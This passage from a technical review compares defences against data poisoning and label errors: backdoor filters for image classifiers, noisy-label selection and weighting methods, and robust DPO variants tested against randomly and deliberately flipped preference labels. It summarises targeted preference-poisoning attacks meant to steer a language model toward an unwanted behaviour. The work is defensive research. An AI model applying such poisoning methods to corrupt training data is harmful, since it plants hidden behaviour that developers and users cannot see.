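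| Train against while the model predicts the label | Teach wrong answers until the model makes the mistake | Weaken the backdoor until the model stops giving the attacker's label | As above, but the counteracting push stops earlier |

If the model predicts 90% of labels correctly, replacing the dropped labels with its predictions gives 441 of the 490 clean samples the right label and 49 a wrong one, whereas deletion would lose all 490. Rare and difficult samples would probably make up a large share of the 49, so the defence can still harm them most.

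### Newer attacks and CLIP-guided separation

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests these methods on a wider range of attacks. The table gives average attack success on CIFAR-10, grouped by type of attack. "Clean-image" attacks change only the labels. The "dynamic" group covers triggers that change with the image, such as WaNet's warping.

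| Type of attack | ABL | ASD | PIPD | CLIP-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger (2 attacks) | 2.8% | 3.7% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Dynamic (4) | 67.0% | 33.8% | 8.4% | 0.3% |
| Clean-label (3) | 2.7% | 66.2% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| Clean-image (2) | 99.8% | 81.1% | 77.3% | 0.3% |
| All 11 | 43.7% | 45.7% | 20.3% | 0.2% |

ASD did badly against clean-label attacks, as expected of a method that drops labels. ABL stopped clean-label attacks but failed against clean-image attacks, where poisoned samples do not have an unusually low loss.

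Some of the older methods' failures may be due to their settings. With ABL, WaNet's attack success rate was 81.2% in these tests but only 2.2% in those of Gao and colleagues, who searched for ABL's best settings against each attack. A real defender cannot do this search because they do not know the trigger. The poisoning rate for clean-label attacks was also higher here than in the earlier tests, where ASD had stopped such an attack.

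Xu and colleagues' own defence checks samples with CLIP, which was not trained on the suspect data. A sample is suspicious if CLIP gives its label a low probability, which suggests that the label is wrong, or if a model briefly trained on the suspect data gives the label a very high probability, which suggests a trigger. The defender flags the most suspicious 10% by each measure and treats a sample as clean if it falls outside the most suspicious 20% by both measures. The defender leaves the remaining samples out of the final training.

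This rule flags 10% to 20% of the data however much of it is poisoned. About 5% was poisoned in these tests, so at least half of the flagged samples were clean. Clean accuracy was still 93.2%, compared with 91.7% without a defence. The defender trains the model only weakly against the flagged samples and also trains it towards CLIP's predictions for them, which gives a clean sample a plausible replacement for its label. In a separate test, average attack success was 53.5% without CLIP's predictions, 13.5% without training against the flagged samples, and 0.1% with both.

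The comparison favours the newer method, since CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images and already classifies CIFAR-10 with about 90% accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, where CLIP's accuracy was 13.4%, one dynamic attack still succeeded every time. Low CLIP accuracy does not always make the defence fail, however, as it worked on some other datasets where CLIP's predictions were also poor.

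### Computation and choice of method

Xu and colleagues also measured training times on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Total time |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17 minutes |
| CLIP-guided | 19 minutes |
| ABL | 36 minutes |
| PIPD | 46 minutes |
| ASD | 2 hours 2 minutes |

Semi-supervised training takes the longest of these. On a subset of ImageNet, Gao and colleagues needed 7.5 hours for ASD and about one hour for ABL. DBD took 62 hours. It first learns from all the images without labels and later also uses semi-supervised training.

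Dropping the labels of flagged samples suits a defender whose filter catches most of the poison but also flags many clean samples, provided that the poison depends on false labels and the defender can spare the extra computation. Training against flagged samples suits a defender who can confidently identify only a few poisoned samples, if these share a trigger with the rest. It can also repair an already backdoored model without retraining it from scratch.

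Deleting suspicious samples is simpler and safer if clean data is plentiful and the filter misses little. Zhao and Wressnegger combine the two approaches in HARVEY, which trains against probably clean samples to build a better detector, then deletes the samples that detector flags. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) aims to find a clean subset that carries enough information, rather than every clean sample. Down-weighting suspicious samples takes less compute than semi-supervised training and is less risky than training against them when the flags are doubtful, but its effect may fade over a long training run.

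Most of this evidence comes from image classification, although *TimeGuard* (2026) extends training-time defence to time-series forecasting. The results may not carry over to isolated label flips, which have no common trigger, so training against one flipped label would do little to counteract the others. With only two labels, pushing the model away from one also pushes it towards the other. The defender is then in effect reversing each suspected flip, and each false positive introduces a new wrong label.

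## Results with random and human labelling errors

An isolated label flip looks much like an ordinary labelling mistake because no trigger connects it to other samples. Methods for label noise handle such mistakes either by weighting samples or by selection, which trains only on samples whose labels are probably correct and so removes the rest.

Researchers often create the labelling errors themselves, and *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (Li and Zhu, 2024) describes the usual methods. Random noise replaces a label with any other class with equal probability. Class-dependent noise replaces it with a similar class, such as "bird" with "plane". Image-dependent noise makes errors more likely on some images than on others of the same class. For real human errors, researchers often use CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, for which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk relabelled the CIFAR images.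 The original labels show which of the new ones are wrong.

### Training on the samples with the lowest loss

In Co-teaching, a selection method from 2018, each of two networks passes the lowest-loss samples in every batch to the other for training. The share of samples that each network passes on in epoch T is

1 − ε · min(T/T₀, 1)

where ε is the estimated share of wrong labels and T₀ is the length of a warm-up period. With 40% wrong labels and a warm-up of ten epochs, the networks start with all the data, use 80% of it in epoch 5 and use 60% from epoch 10 onwards. The share falls because networks usually fit correct labels first and memorise wrong ones later.

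*Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (Pan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared Co-teaching with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Co-teaching raised accuracy from 77.4% to 87.6% with 50% random errors, and from 77.9% to 85.2% with 40% human errors. The gain was smaller with human errors even though fewer labels were wrong. Human errors often repeat the same confusion, so the model learns them faster than random ones and their losses are a weaker sign that the labels are wrong.

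Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Regularly Truncated M-estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels*, identify two faults in training only on low-loss samples. Some of these samples have wrong labels but count as much as the others, and the model never learns from high-loss samples whose labels are correct. If the defender keeps exactly as many samples as there are correct labels, the number of mislabelled samples kept equals the number of correctly labelled samples discarded. For example, if 7,000 of 10,000 labels are correct and 500 of the 7,000 selected samples are mislabelled, the defender has also discarded 500 correctly labelled ones.

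Co-teaching also depends on the estimate of the noise rate ε. On the same human labels, Xia and colleagues measured 75.6% accuracy for Co-teaching and 80.8% for ordinary training. They used an estimated noise rate, and a poor estimate may explain part of the difference from the later result.

### Truncated M-estimators

Xia and colleagues address the first fault by weighting the selected samples. They borrow the weights from robust M-estimators, statistical methods that limit the influence of outliers. One of their three formulas gives a sample with loss L the weight

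(1 + L) / (1 + L + L²/2)

The weight is 0.98 for a loss of 0.2, 0.80 for a loss of 1 and 0.47 for a loss of 3. Truncation then sets the weight to zero for losses above a threshold. To find the threshold without estimating the noise rate, the defender takes the lower half of all losses and adds three standard deviations to their mean.

To address the second fault, the defender regularly switches off truncation for one epoch. The high-loss samples then return at their reduced weights, and the model has a chance to learn the correctly labelled ones.

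The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels, using the formula above.

| Method | Random errors | Class-dependent errors | Image-dependent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.7% | 85.0% | 83.2% |
| Weights alone | 85.0% | 85.4% | 84.3% |
| Cut alone | 85.1% | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| Cut and weights | 86.4% | 90.3% | 88.4% |
| Cut and weights, with regular readmission | 89.4% | 90.8% | 89.3% |
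| Co-teaching | 88.9% | 88.7% | 87.1% |

The cut and the weights worked better together than separately. Readmission helped most with random errors and also made the method less sensitive to the threshold. When the threshold was lowered by 20%, the version without readmission lost almost 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10, while the version with readmission stayed stable.

Used alone, a steeper weighting formula, in which the weight falls exponentially with the loss, reduced accuracy on image-dependent errors to 50.9%, far below that of ordinary training. The small differences in the table are uncertain. Xia and colleagues report results for the cut alone three times, once beside each formula. The cut alone uses none of the formulas, yet its accuracy on image-dependent errors was 86.2%, 86.3% and 70.5%.

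On the hardest label set of CIFAR-10N, in which 40% of the labels are wrong, the full method reached 84.5% to 86.0% accuracy, depending on the formula. These were good results in 2023 for a method that only selects and weights samples. With half the labels randomly wrong, DivideMix, which keeps the suspicious images but drops their labels, reached 95.0%, compared with about 87% for truncated M-estimators. Li and Zhu likewise conclude that semi-supervised methods handle label noise better.

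### Rescuing correctly labelled samples with a high loss

Any threshold on the loss involves a trade-off between precision (the share of selected samples that are correctly labelled) and recall (the share of correctly labelled samples that are selected). Pan and colleagues therefore add a second signal, the trend in the model's predictions.

The signal appeared in CIFAR-10N images with a high average loss over the first 30 epochs. On difficult photographs of dogs with the correct label, the model's probability for "dog" was low but rose faster than its probability for any other class. On photographs of cats that annotators had labelled "dog", the probability for "cat" rose slightly faster than the probability for "dog". Early in training, correct labels outnumber wrong ones and push the model in consistent directions, so its predictions tend to move towards the true class even on mislabelled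 images.

Their method, confidence tracking, works as follows:

1. After each epoch, the defender records the gap between the model's probability for the given label and its probability for each other class.
2. For each class, they apply the Mann–Kendall test, which compares every pair of epochs and counts how often the later gap is larger.
3. If all the gaps show a significant upward trend, they treat the label as correct.
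4. They train on these samples together with those that an existing selection method has chosen.

Thirty epochs give 435 pairs of epochs. At the 1% significance level that Pan and colleagues use, the gap has to be larger at the later epoch in at least 284 pairs, or about 65%. The size of the increase does not matter. An image can pass even when the model gives its label a probability of only 15%, a loss of 1.9.

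The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100. The "loss mixture" divides the samples into two groups by fitting two bell curves to their losses.

| Method | 20% random | 50% random | 40% class-dependent | 40% human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.4% | 46.8% | 45.7% | 52.8% |
| Co-teaching | 70.5% | 64.1% | 59.0% | 62.3% |
| Loss mixture | 69.6% | 64.0% | 65.3% | 60.2% |
| Loss mixture with confidence tracking | 71.4% | 65.2% | 68.8% | 62.7% |

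Confidence tracking raised the loss mixture's average recall across these settings from 69% to 82%. Accuracy improved most for class-dependent and human errors, where loss is least informative. Stronger selection methods benefited less. The best, DIST, improved by about half a percentage point on average over CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Selection also reduced accuracy when the labels were correct. On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, the loss mixture lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 92.9%, and confidence tracking recovered less than half of that drop.

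### Recent comparisons on human errors

Direct comparisons between selection and weighting on human errors are rare, even in work from 2025 and 2026. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) tests a reweighted loss called ANTIDOTE on CIFAR-100N, where it raised accuracy from 55.5% to 62.2%. Pan and colleagues reached 62.7% by selection, but the two results cannot be used to rank the approaches. Accuracy with ordinary training differed by almost three points between the studies, and the ANTIDOTE figures come from the epoch with the best test result, which a defender could not identify in practice.

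The choice of score can matter a great deal. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) tested preregistered predictions about several rules for reducing a dataset to a smaller subset. One rule, EL2N, keeps the samples with the largest prediction errors because difficult samples are often the most informative. When 40% of the human labels were wrong, 92% of the labels in EL2N's subset were wrong, and the model's accuracy was 5.4%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Another rule, AUM, keeps samples for which the model favoured the given label by a wide margin during training. About 1.4% of the labels in its subset were wrong, and accuracy was 76.9%.

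Results on synthetic errors did not always hold for human errors. Two methods in the same study kept the same ranking under every synthetic corruption, but the ranking reversed at 40% human noise. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) found a similar gap for a method that corrects labels and reweights samples. For the mislabelled samples that depend most on correction, the method made the replacement labels more accurate by an average of 13.3 percentage points with random errors on CIFAR-100, but by only 0.7 points with human errors.

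### Reliability weights for preference pairs

For preference data, Luo and colleagues developed reliability-weighted DPO (RW-DPO), in which a weight can reverse a label as well as reduce its influence. Let p be the model's probability that the answer marked as better really is the better one. With a reliability weight w between 0 and 1, the probability of the observed label becomes

w · p + (1 − w) · (1 − p)

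At w = 1, this is p, and the pair trains the model as in ordinary DPO. At w = ½, it is ½ whatever the model predicts, so the pair has no effect on training. At w = 0, it is 1 − p, and the pair trains the model towards the opposite preference. Removing a pair therefore corresponds to w = ½ here, rather than to a weight of 0 as in the other schemes.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye et al., 2025) uses the same formula, with 1 − w as the probability of a flip. It predicts this probability from features such as answer length and how hard the text is to predict, instead of estimating a separate weight for each pair. The method can therefore learn that annotators make more mistakes on long answers, but it depends on choosing features that explain the errors.

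### Why most weights stay at exactly 1

If the weight w of each pair were unconstrained, RW-DPO could treat any label that contradicts the model's prediction as flipped. It therefore adds a penalty to the loss that is zero at w = 1 and rises as w falls. The defender starts from a model trained with ordinary DPO, then alternates between updating the pair weights and training the model.

If the model agrees with a label, so that p is above ½, lowering the weight would make the observed label less likely, and w stays at 1. If the model disagrees, lowering the weight slightly from 1 improves the fit at a rate of (1 − 2p)/p, while the penalty rises at a rate λ. The weight therefore stays at exactly 1 as long as

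p ≥ 1 / (2 + λ)

The penalty has this effect because it rises steeply from the start. If it began with a slope of zero, as a squared penalty would, even the slightest disagreement would lower the weight. In the language-model experiment λ was about 1.34, so a pair kept its full weight unless the model gave its label a probability below 30%. Luo and colleagues divide the model's margins by their typical spread before computing this probability, because the margins grow during training and a fixed threshold would otherwise flag more and more pairs.

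The penalty levels off at very low weights, so under some settings the weight of a strongly contradicted pair can fall to zero, which reverses the pair's label. The language-model experiment used a setting that prevents this by keeping every weight at 0.54 or above. A contradicted pair at 0.54 has at most 8% of the influence it would have under ordinary DPO, so it is nearly removed.

### Removal and reweighting in simulations

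Luo and colleagues also compared RW-DPO with trimmed logistic regression, which removes the pairs that fit worst. They simulated preferences that depend on 10 or 50 features and flipped some labels at random. They then measured how far the estimated parameters were from the true ones. An error of 1 means that the distance equals the length of the true parameter vector.

| Share of labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Removal | RW-DPO |
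|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Removal did badly when there were no flips, probably because it discarded honest disagreements, which made the preferences look stronger than they were. At flip rates of 20% and above, reweighting had only a small advantage. Both methods did well when the flips affected only clear-cut pairs. RW-DPO then flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the clean pairs, while removal discarded 94% of the flips and 0.4% of the clean pairs. The defender in these simulations had clean validation data for choosing each method's settings.

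### A language model trained on flipped preferences

In the main experiment, Luo and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 preference pairs, with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random. They used a separate reward model to compare the trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on unflipped labels. A win rate of 50% means the two models did equally well.

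The main competitor was PLC-DPO, a 2026 method by Cho and colleagues. PLC-DPO uses each pair's margin to estimate the probabilities that the label is correct, that it is flipped, and that the pair is a tie, then mixes the losses for the three cases. Every pair therefore trains the model partly on the reversed label. Two older methods, rDPO and cDPO, apply the same correction to every pair and were given the true flip rate.

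| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO performed equally well within the variation between runs. After two passes through the data, neither got worse as the flip rate rose, but after only one pass, RW-DPO's win rate against the same opponent fell from 46.2% with 10% of labels flipped to 31.6% with 30% flipped.

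RW-DPO achieved this although its flags were not very accurate:

| Share of labels flipped | Flips flagged | Clean pairs flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.8% | 10.8% | 24% |
| 20% | 30.7% | 11.4% | 40% |
| 30% | 29.6% | 12.9% | 50% |

At a flip rate of 20%, RW-DPO caught about 1,220 of 3,970 flips and wrongly flagged about 1,810 clean pairs. Deleting the flagged pairs would therefore have removed more clean pairs than flipped ones. RW-DPO instead lowered the weight of a flagged pair by about a quarter on average, which roughly halves the pair's influence when the model has no strong preference.

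The high win rates may not come mainly from detecting flips. PLC-DPO's corrections fell equally on flipped and clean pairs, at least when Luo and colleagues recomputed them from the final model, yet its win rate was the same. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO without any added flips. This may be because the original labels already contain mistakes, or because limiting the influence of pairs whose labels conflict with the model's predictions helps in general. The benefit also depends on the measure. With 30% flips, RW-DPO predicted the preferred answer in 61.2% of clean test pairs, compared with 65.3% for ordinary DPO.

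### How poisoning differs from labelling errors

Random errors are uncoordinated, and most of these methods rely on that. Confidence tracking depends on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones among similar samples. In the invented dataset, 98% of the samples are clean, but nearly every image with the trigger has the attacker's label. The model's confidence in that label would rise quickly, so the poisoned images would probably pass the test. Because confidence tracking only adds samples to a selection, it could bring back poisoned images that another filter had rejected.

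Labelling errors also have no target, so studies of label noise measure average accuracy, which a backdoor barely changes. Pan and colleagues and Xia and colleagues both use a tenth of the noisy training data as a validation set. Xia and colleagues justify this by noting that when errors are random, accuracy on such a set is closely related to accuracy on clean data. If the training data contained a backdoor, so would the validation set, and a model that had learned the backdoor would score slightly higher than one that had not.

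Labelling errors and poisoning also differ in the number of bad samples. Li and Zhu list datasets of web images with estimated error rates between 8% and 38.5%. At such rates, a method can miss hundreds of wrong labels and still improve accuracy considerably, whereas a few hundred missed poisoned samples can be enough to create a backdoor.

Finally, with random or human errors, no opponent chooses which labels are wrong. One of Luo and colleagues' simulations suggests how much this choice can matter. They flipped labels more often for pairs with a high value of a feature that had a skewed distribution and was irrelevant to the true preference. With 10% of the labels flipped, ordinary DPO learned a preference about 16 degrees away from the true one, and RW-DPO reduced this error to 14 degrees. With 40% flipped, the error was about 58 degrees for both. The simulation represents a biased annotator,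 whereas an attacker could search for the most damaging feature and choose pairs with the defender's weighting rule in mind.

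## Removal and reweighting compared on deliberately flipped preferences

Yang and colleagues compared removal and reweighting as defences against an attacker who chooses which preference labels to flip. Both defences rank the pairs by the same score, so any difference in the results comes from how they treat the highest-ranked pairs, not from how well they detect flipped labels.

### Two rules built on one score

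The score measures how far a flip would move a pair's gradient. In the log-linear model that Yang and colleagues use, an encoder turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, and the model learns one parameter for each number. Let v be the list for the answer marked as better minus the list for the other answer. Whatever the current parameters, a flip changes the pair's gradient by βv, where β is a constant of DPO. The score is the length of this change:

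s = β‖v‖

A pair's score is high when its two answers are very different and near zero when they are almost identical. Swapping the answers reverses v without changing its length, so an attacker cannot change a pair's score by flipping its label.

Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores, where K is the largest number of flips that the defender assumes. Soft-Trim-K keeps them, but gives the pair at rank r a weight of

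exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ)

All other pairs have a weight of 1. A smaller τ brings the rule closer to removal. In the main experiments, K was 48,000 and τ was 20,000. The weights rise from 0.09 for the highest-scoring pair to 0.30 at rank 24,000 and almost 1 at rank 48,000. Together, the 48,000 pairs keep a weight of about 18,200, or 38% of their original total.

Unlike the reliability weights of Luo and colleagues, neither rule is designed to identify flipped pairs, so the share of flipped pairs each one catches depends on which pairs the attacker chooses to flip.

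### How the error splits in two

The split into clean defence bias and surviving attack bias follows from three gradients at the same parameters:

- g_clean, from ordinary DPO on correct labels
- g_defended, from the defence on correct labels
- g_attacked, from the defence on the attacked labels

Adding and subtracting g_defended gives

g_attacked − g_clean = (g_defended − g_clean) + (g_attacked − g_defended)

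The first bracket is the clean defence bias and the second is the surviving attack bias. Each flip changes a pair's gradient by βv, so the surviving attack bias is the sum of wβv over the flipped pairs, divided by the total weight W. The split is this simple only because the weights depend on the scores, which flips cannot change. If the weights depended on the loss, flipping some labels could also change the weights of other pairs.

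To bound the two parts, Yang and colleagues use the fact that no pair's gradient is longer than its score. Let N be the number of pairs, S the sum of the K highest scores, and δ the highest score among the pairs that Trim-K keeps. For Trim-K, the bounds are:

- **Clean defence bias:** (S + Kδ)/N. Deleting the top pairs takes at most S/N out of the average gradient. The remaining pairs each count for 1/(N − K) instead of 1/N, which adds at most Kδ/N.
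- **Surviving attack bias:** Kδ/(N − K). At most K flipped pairs remain, and none has a score above δ.

For Soft-Trim-K, let D be the total weight that the rule takes away and s̄ the average score of all pairs. The bounds are:

- **Clean defence bias:** (D s̄ + Σ(1 − wⱼ)sⱼ)/W, where the sum runs over the K highest-scoring pairs.
- **Surviving attack bias:** the sum of the K largest values of w × s, divided by W. Yang and colleagues also give a simpler but looser bound, (e^(−1/τ) S + Kδ)/W.

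### Comparing the bounds with no defence

Without a defence there is no clean defence bias, and the attack can move the gradient by at most S/N. The full Trim-K bound includes S/N as one of its terms, so it exceeds S/N whenever δ is above zero. The simpler Soft-Trim-K bound is never below S/N either. Both bounds limit the damage from any set of up to K flips, even if the attacker knows the rule, but they do not prove that either rule is better than no defence.

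The table applies the bounds to two invented datasets, with 160,000 pairs and the K and τ given above. For Soft-Trim-K, it uses the tighter bound on the surviving attack bias.

| Scores of the top 30% and the rest | Part of the error | No defence | Trim-K | Soft-Trim-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 0.8 | Clean defence bias | 0 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| | Surviving attack bias | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| | Total | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
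| 2.0 and 0.1 | Clean defence bias | 0 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| | Surviving attack bias | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| | Total | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

If the scores are similar, removal hardly limits the attack, because the attacker can flip pairs just below the cutoff and each flipped pair has more weight in the smaller dataset. If some pairs have much higher scores than the rest, removal almost eliminates the surviving attack bias. Soft-Trim-K has the lower total in the first dataset and the higher total in the second, so neither rule has the better worst case on every dataset. The figures for clean defence bias are probably far too high for real data, since they assume that the gradients combine in the most harmful way.

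Yang and colleagues also convert these bounds into limits on the trained model. If the gradient error is at most B and the loss has a curvature of at least μ, the parameters stay within B/μ of those from clean training, however long training lasts. This holds only if training stays within a limited region around the reference model. Even there, μ can be small, which would make the limit very loose.

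### The experiment

The main experiment used 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset of answers from Reddit. A small frozen encoder turned each prompt and answer into 384 numbers, so the model had 384 parameters. It only assigned probabilities to existing answers. With so few parameters, it could not fit every label, so the reduced weights should have kept their effect throughout the 100,000 training steps.

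In each attack, 48,000 labels were wrong, or 30% of the total. Yang and colleagues describe this as a severe stress test, not an estimate of what attackers do in practice. They compared three ways of choosing the flips:

- **Highest-impact flips:** the attacker flips the 48,000 pairs with the highest scores.
- **Random flips:** every pair is equally likely to be flipped.
- **Targeted flips:** the attacker chooses an unwanted behaviour and flips labels whose combined effect moves the model towards it. The same researchers introduced this attack in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026).

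The outcome measure is how far a model's answer probabilities are from those of a clean model, which was trained by ordinary DPO on the correct labels. The researchers calculated this distance as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence over 100 candidate answers to each of 5,000 held-out prompts. It is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. A value of 0.289 means that the clean model gives the answers it favours about 1.3 times the probability the other model gives them, on a geometric average. A larger divergence does not necessarily mean worse answers, since two models can differ and still be equally good.

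### Results depend on which pairs the attacker flips

The table gives the distance from the clean model, so lower is better.

| Flips | Share of flips in the top K | No defence | Trim-K | Soft-Trim-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-impact | 100% | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Random | 30% | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.037 |
| Targeted | 42% | 0.289 | 0.335 | 0.320 |
| None, K wrongly set to 48,000 | – | 0 | 0.018 | 0.007 |

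Highest-impact flips are the ideal case for Trim-K, because the defender removes exactly the pairs that the attacker flipped. The remaining data is the same as when the defender applies Trim-K to clean data, so the distance is 0.018 in both rows, and all of that error is clean defence bias. Under Soft-Trim-K, the flipped pairs keep 38% of their weight, and their share of the total weight falls from 30% to 14%. The distance for Soft-Trim-K is 0.064, compared with 0.007 on clean data, so most of the error comes from the weight left on the flipped pairs.

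When the flips are random, the ranking does not show which labels are wrong. The top K pairs include 30% of the flips and 30% of the clean pairs, so neither rule changes the flipped share of the total weight. Both distances were slightly lower than without a defence. These are averages over ten random sets of flips, with standard deviations of 0.001 to 0.003, so the gain from Trim-K in particular is small compared with the variation.

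Both rules made the targeted attack more damaging. Trim-K removed 20,232 flipped pairs but also 27,768 clean ones, so the flipped share fell only from 30% to 25%. Measured by the flipped pairs' total score, it removed 59% of the attack, yet the model still ended up further from the clean model.

Part of the reason is that the deleted clean pairs also had high scores and had been counteracting the attack. A flatter loss probably contributed too. Each pair adds curvature to the loss in proportion to the square of its score, so deleting the highest-scoring pairs flattens the loss and lets the surviving flips move the parameters further. However, the targeted result comes from a single set of flips, and another target could give a different overlap.

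When the defender wrongly assumed an attack on clean data, Soft-Trim-K did less than half as much damage as Trim-K. If the defender correctly sets K to zero, both rules become ordinary DPO and do no damage.

### Adding a penalty for leaving the reference model

Yang and colleagues also tested both rules with a form of L2 regularisation, which adds

(λ/2) ‖θ − θ_ref‖²

to the loss. This penalises the model for moving its parameters θ away from those of the reference model, θ_ref. The penalty raises the curvature from μ to μ + λ, so the surviving flips move the model less. But it also holds the model back when the labels are correct. If the training region has radius R, the limit on the distance between the parameters changes from B/μ to (B + λR)/(μ + λ), which can be higher or lower.

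The table gives the distances with λ = 0.001.

| Flips | Penalty alone | Penalty and Trim-K | Penalty and Soft-Trim-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, K = 0 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Random | 0.087 | 0.092 | 0.089 |
| Highest-impact | 0.109 | 0.080 | 0.093 |
| Targeted | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

Against targeted flips, the penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.289 to 0.130. Adding Trim-K reduced it by a further 9%, and adding Soft-Trim-K by 5%. Removal, which was harmful without the penalty, thus helped slightly with it, perhaps because the penalty replaces some of the curvature lost by deleting pairs.

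The penalty is a poor choice in the other cases. It increased the distance under Trim-K from 0.018 to 0.080 against highest-impact flips and more than doubled it against random ones. A defender who does not know how the attacker chose the flips cannot tell which case applies.

### Does the score matter?

Removing 48,000 pairs could help for reasons unrelated to their scores. To test this, Yang and colleagues removed the same number of pairs at random instead of using Trim-K, and randomly reassigned Soft-Trim-K's weights. They kept the penalty in every case and repeated each test ten times. The table shows how much further from the clean model the random versions ended up than the originals. A negative number means the random version did better.

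| Flips | Random removal compared with Trim-K | Shuffled weights compared with Soft-Trim-K |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-impact | +0.028 | +0.015 |
| Targeted | +0.009 | +0.005 |
| Random | −0.004 | −0.002 |
| None, K wrongly set to 48,000 | −0.009 | −0.004 |

The score-based rules were better in all ten trials against highest-impact flips and all ten against targeted flips. Random removal left distances of about 0.108 and 0.127 respectively, little better than the penalty alone, so most of the added benefit came from the choice of pairs.

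When the flips were random or absent, choosing pairs by score was worse than choosing them at random. High-scoring pairs have the most influence on an ordinary model, so losing them changes it more. The random versions left untouched 35,256 pairs with a score of zero, which contribute nothing to the gradient. Many of these scores may be zero because the encoder reads only the first 256 tokens, which a long Reddit post can fill before the answers begin.

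### Smaller attacks

Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack at several flip rates on SHP and two other preference datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, using 6,000 training pairs from each. They measured the distance over two candidate answers per prompt instead of 100, so these numbers are not comparable with the earlier ones. The defender knew how many preferences had been flipped.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | No defence | Trim-K | Soft-Trim-K | Penalty alone | Penalty and Trim-K |
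|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| SHP | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.117 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.134 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

At a flip rate of 5%, no defence was clearly better than ordinary DPO, and the penalty at least doubled the distance. At 10%, the penalty still gave no benefit on two of the three datasets, but from 20% upwards it helped on all three. The favourable results for the penalised rules therefore apply to attacks that control a large part of the data. Even at 30%, Trim-K added little to the penalty, a difference of at most 0.004.

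### Misjudging the number of flips

The guarantees hold only if K is at least the true number of flips. In another test, the attacker always flipped 20% of the labels, while the number of flips the defender assumed varied. The table gives the results for SHP.

| Assumed share of flips | Trim-K | Soft-Trim-K | Penalty and Trim-K | Penalty and Soft-Trim-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
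| 8% | 0.081 | 0.078 | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| 16% | 0.088 | 0.080 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 32% | 0.089 | 0.082 | 0.036 | 0.037 |

Without the penalty, the distance grew with K, the assumed number of flips, and Soft-Trim-K was less sensitive to K than Trim-K was. The choice of K hardly mattered when the penalty was included.

The researchers also chose K by minimising the distance to the clean model on held-out pairs. Over the three datasets, this selected K = 0 (no trimming) in 16 of 18 runs without the penalty, and the largest available value, 32%, in 15 of 18 runs with it. The best K by this measure is therefore not an estimate of how many labels the attacker flipped. A real defender could not choose K this way, because the method needs a model trained on correct labels.

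### Noise-rate correction and other defences

Methods designed for random errors can fail badly when an attacker chooses the flips. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, developed rDPO, which corrects the loss for a known rate ε of random flips. If ℓ is the loss for the observed label and ℓ′ is the loss for the opposite one, the corrected loss is

((1 − ε)ℓ − εℓ′) / (1 − 2ε)

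The observed label is right with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε. Averaging over the two cases cancels the loss for the wrong label and leaves exactly the loss for the correct one.

Yang and colleagues gave rDPO the true flip rate and compared it with three other methods. They implemented each method for the log-linear model rather than using the methods' published experiments.

| Method | No flips | Random | Highest-impact | Targeted |
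|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

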